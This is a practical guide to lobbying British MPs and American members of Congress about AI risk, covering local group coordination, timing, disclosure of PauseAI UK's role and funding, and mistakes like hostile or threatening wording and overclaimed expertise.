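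WriteToThem lists stronger measures for people who get no reply, including a letter to the local newspaper and a complaint to the MP's local party. These suit someone whose benefits have stopped, but if a constituent hopes to win the MP's support on AI, a complaint to the party would probably end the conversation. An American can instead contact the other two members of Congress who represent them, and anyone in Britain can write to a member of the House of Lords, since Lords have no constituencies.

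### Coordinating a local group

A group can agree on a request and a date without agreeing on a text. WriteToThem's *Building big impact locally* recommends "prompts, not paragraphs": organisers send a few questions, and each member writes around them. Fewer people will take part, WriteToThem concedes, but the messages may achieve more. For a group in Marlbury, the prompts might be:

- What do you do, and does anything in your work resemble this problem?
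- When did you start to worry about AI, and why?
- Has our MP said or done anything related to it?
- Ask the MP to put our question to the technology secretary, in your own words.

Members should write their letters before reading each other's, or they will borrow phrases. They should also be careful with phrases from campaign briefings. PauseAI UK sent a memo to every MP before a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches, so an MP may recognise its wording.

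The best timing differs between the two countries. Many congressional offices report only the subjects that drew the most messages in a given period, so members of an American group should all write in the same week, ideally before a committee meets. PauseAI advises holding any meeting at least one or two weeks before a vote. In Britain, a sudden wave of messages can be less effective. A parliamentary researcher told WriteToThem that when 50 similar messages arrive on top of 50 ordinary ones, the MP learns only that someone has persuaded 50 people to write. The researcher said the MP is much more likely to take notice if 50 people write over a month "in different ways and through different routes". Twelve people in Marlbury could send three letters a week for four weeks and then ask for a meeting.

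One member should keep a list of who wrote, when, and what the office replied. If the MP tells one person that the minister has answered, the others shouldn't ask again.

PauseAI UK has the much bigger ambition of getting 20 volunteers in every constituency to email their MP and attend the same meeting. Its model is the American sugar industry, whose supporters once called a politician's phone for five weeks. An MP would find 20 people with the same request hard to ignore, but would reasonably ask who had organised them.

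The group should answer that question in advance, in every letter and at the start of every meeting. "We're members of PauseAI UK, which suggested this campaign, and we're all volunteers" is enough if it is true. Members should also know which organisation they belong to and who funds it, because a volunteer who can't explain this will look evasive even if they have nothing to hide. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI Global covered those costs until the middle of 2026, when PauseAI UK had to start raising its own money. PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

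### Mistakes that cost credibility

Hostility is the easiest mistake to make when someone believes lives are at stake. The junior staffer who reads "You people are sleepwalking us to our deaths" has no power over AI policy but decides whether to pass the letter on. Anger at AI companies is safer than anger at the office, but it still leaves less room for the request.

People who write to legislators about extinction need to be careful not to sound threatening. Someone who writes "You will pay for this when it happens" may mean that history or voters will judge the legislator, but a staffer can't know that and may have to report it. WriteToThem can ban people who send abusive or threatening messages, or who send a representative many messages in a short time. A constituent who wants to mention their vote can say, "This will affect how I vote," which is clearly not a threat of violence.

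Claims of expertise are easy to check. Someone who writes "As an AI researcher" should actually do research on AI, and someone who has taken an online course can say that they took one. Exaggeration is especially damaging because the rest of the letter depends on the reader trusting the writer's account of what scientists think.

Making several requests in one letter causes the same problems as making several in one meeting. The writer should pick one and save the others for later months.

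Finally, people often write to the wrong legislator, usually because someone else's MP or senator is famous for caring about AI. By convention, British MPs don't take up matters for each other's constituents. w4mp's *Protocol clarified on representing constituents*, guidance for MPs' staff, notes that nobody has defined the convention very clearly and tells staff to use common sense and refer such people to their own MP. Someone in Cornwall who admires Alex Sobel should write to their own MP, and can ask that MP to talk to Sobel.
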